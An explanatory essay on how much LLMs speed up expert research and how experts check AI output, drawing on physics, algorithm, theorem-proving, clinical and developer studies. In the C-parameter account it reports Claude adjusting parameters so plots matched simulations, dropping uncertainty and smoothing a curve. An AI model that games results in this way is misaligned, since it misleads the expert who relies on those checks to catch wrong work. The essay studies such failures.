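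Chandra and colleagues initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several other problems. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, every human solution turned out to contain a subtle error. After the specialists corrected the errors, the model's answers proved to be right. Other benchmarks have had similar trouble, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations.

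Since the human solutions contained errors, an expert who has derived a result could use an agent as a second, independent solver, much as reviewers can use an LLM as a second extractor. Checking whether the agent gets the same answer costs a few dollars.

The score of 49 out of 50 measures the model alone, not an expert working with it. Chandra and colleagues believe that expert feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents, but they did not test this or time anyone using an agent. They ran each agent only once in each setting. For GPT-6 Astra, a 95% interval on problems like these would run from about 89% to nearly 100%. They graded only final answers, so the score doesn't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

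With a model this accurate, the time saved depends mainly on how long the answer takes to check, as with extraction. If an expert can check a day's calculation with an hour of tests, the model saves most of the day, but it saves nothing if the expert has to repeat the calculation to trust it.

Models can also do some calculations that experts had not managed. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from particle physics, his former field. Researchers knew how to solve it in principle, but it seemed to need too much computation. Claude solved it about a month later. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026) reported two results on black holes, one of which completed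 a calculation that physicists had set up more than 20 years earlier.

### Two weeks on a physics paper

*Vibe physics* is the most detailed account of an expert deriving a new result with an LLM. Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. The aim was to correct the prediction at the Sudakov shoulder, a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations fail.

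Schwartz chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student. The methods existed, the goal was clear, and he was confident he could do the calculation himself. He limited himself to text prompts, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. When he asked for the entire paper in a single prompt, every leading model failed.

Schwartz then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude did the tasks one at a time and wrote a summary of each so that it could look up the results later. After three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the theory agreed with the simulations, but Schwartz had not yet read the draft carefully.

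| What was wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes | An instruction to compare the draft with the notes |
| Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match | A question about a logarithm that looked out of place |
| Claude had dropped part of the uncertainty and smoothed a curve | The plot looked too good |
| Claude had asserted that a quantity grew linearly when it grew quadratically | A request to derive it from scratch |
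| There were various bugs in the equations and code | Cross-checks that are standard in the field |
| The central formula came from a different physical system | Hours of checking by the physicist |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed some terms | The physicist's own reading |

The adjusted plots are especially worrying because physicists rely on comparing theory with simulation to check their results. Agreement between the two is good evidence when they are independent, but Claude had access to both and changed one to match the other. An expert who looked only at the plots would have become more confident in a wrong result.

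The most serious error was in the central formula, because every later result depended on it. The formula splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. It looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the mistake at first. Finding it took hours. He then told Claude, in two sentences, which part was wrong and that it should derive that part from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that followed.

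The cross-checks also needed someone who knew which ones to ask for. They included taking limits in which the answer was already known, and checking that the result didn't depend on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. Claude did not run these checks unprompted, but did each in about five minutes when asked. Schwartz thinks a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks for each. In the simple model of time and undetected error, the LLM made checking much faster, but how many errors the checks caught still depended on the expert.

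Asking other models to check the work helped somewhat. GPT solved an integral that Claude could not, and the models caught some of each other's errors. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but they sometimes missed the same terms, as the table shows.

The project took Schwartz two weeks with an LLM. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. Compared with working alone, that is a speedup of roughly 6.5 to 11 times, and his own figure is tenfold. The estimate could be too low for ordinary use, because his rules stopped him from correcting a formula directly. But he wrote about a project that worked, on a problem chosen to suit the model, and nobody did the same calculation without AI for comparison.

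A tenfold gain on one project also does not mean ten times as many papers. When Schwartz wrote the account, he was using LLMs in all his research and usually ran four or five projects at once, but he was not publishing a paper every two weeks and said he saw no reason to. He had moved to more ambitious problems, and most of his attempts at them failed.

### Choosing problems that are easy to check

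In a second account, *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pushing Claude through problems he had picked and let it look for problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculations that an LLM can run and extend.

In *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), a person sets the targets and standards. Claude plans the calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones where necessary, testing them on cases with known answers. The programs, rather than Claude, compute every number and symbol, which removes many opportunities for algebra mistakes.

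Answers to these problems can also be tested unusually rigorously. Many of the problems involve Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict the outcomes of particle collisions. Claude looks for an exact formula for the integral, and a separate program can compute the integral numerically to hundreds of digits. A wrong formula might match the first six digits by luck but is very unlikely to match the first 200. The user can therefore be confident in a formula without following how Claude found it, which was not possible with most of the C-parameter calculation.

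Earlier work on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, had a similar advantage. Anthropic (2026) describes how physicists calculated the simplest cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the formula independently. The physicists could check the formula against a known relation between cases with different numbers of gluons and a theorem about what happens as one gluon's energy becomes very small.

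A correct calculation can still answer the wrong question. *Solver Agent* (2026), which describes another system for physics calculations, points out that a model can give a tool the wrong input and that a well-organised record can document a flawed argument. But the record does give reviewers specific steps to check.

A correct answer may also be of little interest. Claude found uses for the BootLoops methods in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz worked with specialists in those fields to find questions they cared about. Choosing problems whose answers are easy to check reduces the expert's verification work, but someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving.

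### When the model finds the proof

In the work on 3SUM, a model found the main idea before the experts became involved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for n numbers, and many computer scientists believed no method could reduce the exponent. They used this belief, called the 3SUM hypothesis, to argue that many other problems were hard too.

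*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone would cut the work by only about 1%, but the hypothesis was that no algorithm could have an exponent below 2. The same method refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

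An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases, with no human input during the session. In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.

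The two researchers had tried similar approaches without success. The model's algorithm adapts a known method for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) so that it skips work on unneeded entries. Most such methods can't be adapted this way.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand and simplify the algorithm. They replaced one part of the model's argument with known results, which clarified the connection to earlier work. They also strengthened the result, developed a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute some related conjectures. Their paper appeared in October, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

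Calculating a speed gain makes little sense here, since nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed without the model, or whether they would have succeeded. The value gain was clearly large. The researchers' work also changed from searching for an algorithm to understanding one and finding out what else it could do.

A model's proof can be useful even when it is wrong. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) reports that Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck for a couple of years on a problem about jamming, in which a disordered material suddenly becomes rigid. Claude's first proof had many errors, but its approach looked promising, and the two physicists developed it into a surprisingly simple solution.

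None of these projects had a comparison group, so they can't provide an estimate like the one from METR's trial of programmers. A similar trial would be feasible for problems like those in TheoPhysEval, which take about a day and have known answers. A trial on problems like 3SUM would be much harder, because the unaided group might produce nothing for years.

### Letting a program check the proof

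Mathematicians can hand much of the verification to a program. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked. A single invalid step makes the proof fail, so errors can't build up unnoticed, and the reader doesn't have to trust the author.

After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished their paper, Anthropic used an internal model to prove the paper's main results in Lean. These proofs cover the new running times for lists of whole numbers and for networks, but not the versions for real numbers or the refutations of related conjectures.

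A much larger example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with a long argument that few people can follow in full. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof checked by computer. A team of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days using a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, the proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean.

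No human could check a proof of that length line by line, and even one mistake per million lines would leave 13 in the proof. Lean removes this problem because the agents had to correct each invalid step before the proof could pass Lean's check.

The expert still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone mistyped Fermat's theorem so that it covered only exponents both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such exponents exist, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

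For Fermat's theorem, this is easy to check. Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A separate program confirmed that this statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra axiom that assumes the result. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A mistake in one of these statements could have wasted their time, but it couldn't have made Lean accept a false final theorem.

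New results are often harder to state formally. A theorem about the speed of an algorithm depends on a definition of what a computer can do in one step. If the definition allowed arithmetic on numbers of any length in one step, an enormous amount of work could count as a single step, and Lean would still accept the proof. An expert has to read such definitions closely, but they are far shorter than the proof.

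The checker itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem pass. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anyone can recheck an older proof in the corrected version, so such bugs seem a smaller risk than a badly stated theorem.

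A checked proof of a known theorem doesn't necessarily teach mathematicians anything new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks a checked proof of it reveals a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics. For an expert with a new proof, a model may be able to produce a checked version that others can trust before they understand it.

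Physicists can use this kind of checking less often, because their derivations usually rest on approximations and on assumptions about which effects matter. Lean can confirm that a result follows from those assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit the system being studied. In the C-parameter project, Claude's central formula came from a different physical system. Lean would have accepted any valid derivation from that formula if it had been entered as an assumption.

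## How do checking habits and awareness of errors change the result?

Lean can check a formal proof, but no tool checks a literature review or a regression as reliably, so researchers have to check these themselves. They may miss an LLM's mistake because they don't know that LLMs make mistakes of that kind. They may know but not check, because they are busy or the answer looks right. Or they may check and fail to see what is wrong.

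Knowing that LLMs make errors helps experts catch them only if it leads them to check more often or more effectively. Suppose an expert checks 60% of an LLM's answers, and checking exposes half of the wrong ones among them. The expert catches 30% of the errors, the same share as a glance catches in the simple model of time and undetected error. Checking every answer this way would raise the share to 50%. Using a check that exposes 90% of wrong answers, but still on only 60% of answers, would raise it to 54%, and doing both would raise it to 90%.

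Overreliance means accepting output that the user could and should have rejected, as when someone skips an easy check. A user who checks as well as their knowledge allows and still misses an error is not overrelying on the LLM, but the error still ends up in the finished work. Telling people to be more careful will help those who skip checks much more than those who lack the knowledge to catch the error.

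### What each kind of check can miss

The costs below are rough and vary with the task.

| Check | Cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the output | A few minutes | Anything plausible, and anything left out |
| Going to the source | About a minute per fact with a page number, much longer without | Omissions, and mistakes in the source itself |
| Redoing the step independently | Nearly as long as doing the step by hand | Mistakes common to both attempts, such as a misread question |
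| Running a test | Seconds, once someone has written the test | Whatever the test doesn't cover |

Suppose an LLM reports that 8% of the participants dropped out of a clinical trial. The right figure is 14%, because 8 of the 100 people on the drug and 20 of the 100 on the placebo dropped out. Rereading the LLM's answer won't expose the mistake, because 8% is an ordinary drop-out rate. Going to the source may not either, because the paper gives 8% as the drug group's rate and a hurried reader may stop there. A reader who counts the drop-outs again will find 28 out of 200. Checking how many people finished would also expose the mistake, because 184 should have finished if 8% of 200 had left, but the paper's final table has only 172.

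The quickest way to test a program is to run it and look at the output. This exposes crashes and absurd results, but not an analysis that silently drops some of the data and gives a believable answer. Comparing the number of rows before and after each step takes a little longer but would catch that mistake.

An LLM can check work quickly, but it may repeat its own mistakes or miss mistakes made by others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, missed nearly all the errors planted in extracted data.

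### Physicians and radiologists given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects physicians from an LLM's errors. In their 2025 trial, they gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*), the course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

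NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a study that randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical mistakes. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from being misled by a wrong suggestion. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much. The trial also can't distinguish physicians who didn't question the suggestion from those who questioned it but couldn't find the mistake. Checking is harder than usual in a fictitious case because a physician can't examine the patient again.

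The gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones, because the comparison group got good advice rather than none. It also understates the effect on physicians who consulted ChatGPT, because it includes some who never did, and its errors can't have affected them. If 70% consulted it, the average gap among those who did would be about 1.4 times the overall gap.

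A study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience helps. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates them by experience:

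| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the tool's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, though they still got most of the mammograms wrong. If a tool is usually right, average accuracy can therefore hide how much the user's expertise matters. These figures imply that with three suggestions in ten wrong, the most experienced group would be right 71% of the time and the least experienced 62%. With only one in 40 wrong, the difference would shrink from about ten points to three.

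The study tested how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use an LLM. The advice was often wrong, and a radiologist at work would probably stop trusting a tool like that. But the ten right answers at the start resemble how many people come to trust an LLM. They try it on a few questions whose answers they know, it does well, and they then use it on harder ones.

Dratsch's percentages also lack an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had one. In that study, correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Wrong advice can therefore mislead people who could have worked out the answer themselves.

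Harm was much rarer in a trial of a model that reads images of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), accuracy fell because the pathologist adopted the model's mistake.

The pathologists did not necessarily reject the other nine in ten wrong predictions. Some may have been on slides they would have misread anyway, where adopting the model's mistake would not lower their accuracy. These were also errors the model actually made, whereas Dratsch and Qazi chose the errors their participants saw. Still, the pathologists could see the slides and had learned to read them without help, which is about the best position an expert can be in to check a prediction.

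### Do explanations, warnings and answering first help?

Explanations may not protect users from AI errors, even though they let users judge the reasoning as well as the answer, according to two studies cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests LLMs on second opinions in medicine. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

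When an LLM explains its own answer, the explanation also needs checking. If it cites evidence outside the system, such as a page of a paper or a laboratory result, the user can check the answer against that evidence. But a fluent explanation that only argues for a wrong answer may make the user more likely to accept the error.

The review of medical education also found that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate, which is when checking would be most useful. This suggests that making output easier to check may do more than urging people to check it. A brief warning that LLMs make mistakes adds little to what Qazi's physicians had learned in a 20-hour course, so I would not expect it to protect people whom the course did not.

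Showing users the model's confidence could help them spend their checking time better, if that confidence is informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 drafts are wrong. A careful check takes 25 minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a glance takes five minutes and catches 30%. The model marks 30 drafts as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| How the expert checks 100 drafts | Checking time | Errors left |
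|---|---|---|
| Glances at all of them | 500 min | 14 |
| Checks the 30 uncertain ones carefully and glances at the rest | 1,100 min | 5 |
| Checks all of them carefully | 2,500 min | 2 |

Compared with glancing at everything, the targeted check removes nine more errors and a fully careful check removes 12 more, so the targeted check achieves three-quarters of the improvement in 30% of the extra time. But if the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 30 uncertain drafts would include only about six of the wrong ones, and roughly ten errors would remain after the same 1,100 minutes. In the lung pathology trial, assistance raised accuracy at every level of the model's confidence, so low confidence is a reason to check an answer rather than ignore it.

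Experts can also form an answer before seeing the LLM's. This keeps their judgement independent of the suggestion, and any disagreement shows them where to look. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved physicians' diagnoses relative to conventional resources. Physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so some of them were probably overruling it when it was right. That is also a checking failure, and more suspicion of the AI would make it worse.

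Experts who write their own answer before reading the LLM's lose most of the time it could save them. A two-hour analysis still takes two hours, plus the time for prompting and comparison. Answering first makes more sense for a judgement that takes a few minutes, or when accuracy matters more than speed.

A quicker version is to write down a rough expectation. An economist might note the likely sign and size of a coefficient before an agent runs the regression. This takes a minute or two and would expose an error that reversed the coefficient's sign, but not one that changed its value from 0.21 to 0.26.

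### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

People learn to detect errors through experience, and using an LLM can change how they learn to do so. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They were randomly assigned to build two features using Trio with or without an AI assistant, which could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

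The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts, which used up much of the time they might have saved.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors, including errors about the concepts in the quiz, and had to solve them on their own. Anthropic suggests this is how they learned to debug. If so, developers who used the assistant missed practice that would later have helped them check its code.

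Anthropic's researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
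| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the developers who coded by hand. They took 23 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the 12 people in the bottom three rows. On these figures, understanding the code took no extra time on average, although handing over the whole task was quickest.

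The people in the last row did check their code, but they did so by asking the assistant. They were the slowest and learned the least.

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers, and those who kept asking the AI for fixes may have been struggling from the start. This makes the comparison between patterns much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison (50% against 67%). Anthropic tested people only minutes after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasts.

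For experienced researchers, the result applies most directly to methods they don't yet know. A statistician who has an agent write a familiar regression already knows what can go wrong, but one who has it apply an unfamiliar method is in much the same position as these developers, and may finish the project no better able to check the next one. An early-career biologist interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

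### What scientists do after the first answer

*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), examined how often scientists question an LLM in ordinary work. It analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

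*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), 智东西's Chinese summary of the study, reports that scientists followed up on 38% of requests about writing and communication, 34% of those about research software, and 34% of those about analysing evidence and theory. In a survey of participants, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct output, which 45.4% named.

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with errors, so the one-third is not the share of answers that scientists check. The rate was highest for writing, where people often want a shorter paragraph or a different tone. A follow-up may also clarify a vague request. And when a scientist asks ChatGPT whether its answer is right, the reply may repeat the mistake.

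Many checks don't appear in the chat. A scientist who opens the cited paper, runs the code or repeats a calculation by hand has no reason to write back if everything is fine. Someone who checks every answer and finds fault with a third of them would therefore have the same follow-up rate as someone who questions a third of the answers and accepts the rest unread.

The link with expertise is ambiguous for the same reason. Scientists may be more careful with difficult requests, but ChatGPT may also give worse first answers to them, so that the same level of care produces more complaints. Separating these explanations requires knowing which answers were wrong. The OpenAI team could not determine this because, to protect the scientists' privacy, it used automated classifiers instead of reading the messages.

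A Stanford group studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic (2026), which gave the group access to the data, reports that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word, but varied in how well they understood it. Rewriting a paragraph shows that someone has read it, but not that they have checked it for errors, since they can improve every sentence and leave a wrong number in place.

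For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who used LLMs for academic writing, ranging from doctoral students to faculty in computer science, biology, English and political science. All of them already knew that LLMs make errors. One said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." They had seen LLMs invent papers and attribute findings to the wrong source, and they rarely let one draft a related work section on its own.

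Researchers moved between tools. They might find papers with one, summarise them with another and then compare the summary with the original PDF. One researcher copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed. That takes seconds and catches an invented reference, but it can't show whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for. Researchers valued tools such as NotebookLM for checking this, because they link a statement to a place in the paper.

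Researchers also had to repeat their checks after each revision, because an LLM revising a paragraph could move a citation to a different claim or turn a careful statement into a stronger one. With three rounds of rewriting, a 20-minute citation check becomes 80 minutes, including the check of the original. It takes less time to finish the rewriting first and check once, or to ask the LLM to change only specific sentences and then compare the versions with software that highlights differences.

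Eight people who agreed to be interviewed can't show how common these habits are, and people tend to describe themselves as careful. Most ICML reviewers who used LLMs also said they had checked the output carefully. But larger surveys also suggest that checking is a burden. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that surveyed more than 600 scientists, respondents reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

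Careful users may want to check more when they use newer agents. In 2026, Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists, who worried about subtle inaccuracies and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out and whether it followed the method they asked for. They cannot learn either by comparing the final answer with its cited sources.

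### When more checking is worth the time

More checking pays when it prevents errors that would cost more than the checking does. That depends heavily on how often the LLM is wrong. Return to the two-hour task from the simple model, and suppose that 20 more minutes of checking raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 90%. Every error caught also costs two hours to redo the work. The extra checking then breaks even when an undetected error would cost the following amount of time:

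| Share of drafts that are right | Break-even cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 95% | 13 hours |
| 99% | 58 hours |

As models improve, carefully checking every draft becomes harder to justify for routine work, but it remains worthwhile where an error could lead to a retraction or harm a patient. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists adopted a harmful mistake about once in 439 observations. If an extra minute on every observation had prevented all of these mistakes, preventing each one would have taken a little over seven hours of pathologists' time, which may well be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis.

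These calculations require an estimate of how often the LLM is wrong, and a few good experiences are a poor basis for one. If a researcher checks 30 randomly chosen entries in a table and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. After 300 clean entries, it is probably below 1%. The estimate only applies to the kind of work that was checked, because a model that extracts sample sizes perfectly may still often get statistical results wrong.

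Each extra minute of checking also catches fewer errors than the last. On the curve from search theory that Lijo uses, if 25 minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, another 25 minutes raises this only to 99%. If four in five drafts are right, the second 25 minutes would catch fewer than two more errors per hundred tasks, and each would take about 23 hours of checking to find. A different kind of check would probably use the time better, since a second reading tends to miss what the first one missed.

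Checking cancels the speed gain once it takes longer than the work the LLM saved. If 80% of drafts are right and the researcher catches 90% of errors, that happens after about 93 minutes of checking for the two-hour task, and after about 20 minutes for a specialist who could do the same task in half an hour. The specialist might still want the LLM as a second opinion, but would have to justify using it by the quality of the result.

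Spending more time on checking helps least when the user cannot recognise the error. A researcher using an unfamiliar statistical method can reread an agent's code all afternoon without noticing that it makes a wrong assumption. Running the code on artificial data with a known answer might expose the problem in ten minutes, and so might a colleague who has used the method.

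## How well do experts judge their own gains?

Experts need to know roughly how much time an LLM saves them to decide when it is worth using, and most judge this by how the work felt. METR knows of only one field experiment that compared people's impressions with a measured effect on the same work, which was its own early-2025 trial of open-source developers.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
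|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had taken 80, but the measured effect implies 119. Given the interval around the measured effect, this belief was too optimistic by 22 to 59 percentage points. We can therefore be more confident that they overestimated how much AI helped them than that it slowed them down much.

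The outside experts did worse, although Becker and colleagues gave them details of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time and went wrong only when they compared work with and without AI. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both conditions, and the times they reported for each task agreed well with the screen recordings. If they had averaged their own reported times, they would have seen that the AI tasks took longer.

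People don't always overestimate their gains. In a 2022 experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers who had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished in 55.8% less time, while participants estimated the gain at 35% on average. But the interval around the measured effect (21% to 89%) includes 35%, and the average estimate includes developers who had only watched a one-minute demonstration. It's also unclear whether participants meant 35% less time or 35% more output per hour, which is equivalent to only 26% less time.

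### Less effort can feel like less time

One of METR's developers said that working with AI "felt like less effort", which is easy to confuse with taking less time. The best evidence on this comes from the general public. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 American adults did simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or editing a text, either alone or with GPT-4o. The average time did not differ significantly, but people rated the work 0.61 points less effortful with GPT-4o on a seven-point scale.

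The same team ran a larger set of experiments with 2,691 people for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026). People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted their time without AI well (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but they expected to take 43.3 seconds with AI and took 86.2. Writing prompts alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take with AI.

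Experience with AI made this worse. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were then more likely than those who had worked alone to believe it would save time on further easy tasks, and they chose it more often (44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7%).

The tasks were very short, and the people who predicted the times were not the ones who did the work. The experiments therefore show that people expect too much of AI and that effort can fall without time falling, but not that people who have just finished a task mistake less effort for less time.

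*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who tried an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, from December 2024 to February 2025. Before the pilot, 25 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours. With the scribe, six said so. Ratings of mental demand fell by 46%. But the records system logged a fall of 3.6 minutes a day in out-of-hours work, which could be chance, and 13.6 minutes a day in all time spent on notes.

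Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe may have relieved mental load more than it saved time. The comparison between the survey and the logs is rough, because the survey covered everyone, the logs covered only the 45 heaviest users, and there was no control group. But the heaviest users would presumably have saved more time than the others, so it is harder to attribute the small logged saving to the difference in who was covered.

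### Memorable successes and a missing comparison

Users may also remember the times AI worked well and forget the small delays. Suppose an LLM saves an hour on each of two tasks and wastes 20 minutes on each of eight others. The user has lost 40 minutes overall, but the two successes are easier to recall.

A finding about GitHub Copilot fits this explanation. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a study that combined usage data with developers' opinions found that how productive they felt was most closely related to how often they accepted Copilot's suggestions. An accepted suggestion is a visible success, while the seconds spent reading and rejecting others are easy to overlook. But a high acceptance rate may also mean that the tool was helping, so this is only weak support.

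The third possible cause is that users never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR's developers did other tasks without it, but these were a poor guide. The 19% slowdown added about 20 minutes to a typical task, while the developers' forecasts of unaided time had a standard deviation of more than an hour. With only about eight tasks with AI and eight without, a developer could hardly have noticed the difference. Their estimate of the speedup from AI fell only from 24% to 20% during the trial, as one would expect if they had learned little.

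This matters more for long projects than for short tasks. People can estimate fairly well how long it takes to edit a paragraph, but a researcher who has never built a particular simulation by hand has little basis for saying it would have taken three weeks.

### What 349 technical workers reported

The 349 respondents to METR's 2026 survey included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

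The median reported value gain was 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question, and the median reported speed gain was 3x. Only one question also covered other years, and its median value gain was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

The 1.3x for 2025 is close to the speedup METR's developers believed they had at the time. They thought they were taking 20% less time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually working at about 0.84 times their unaided speed. The agreement suggests that people remember their earlier beliefs consistently, even if those beliefs were wrong.

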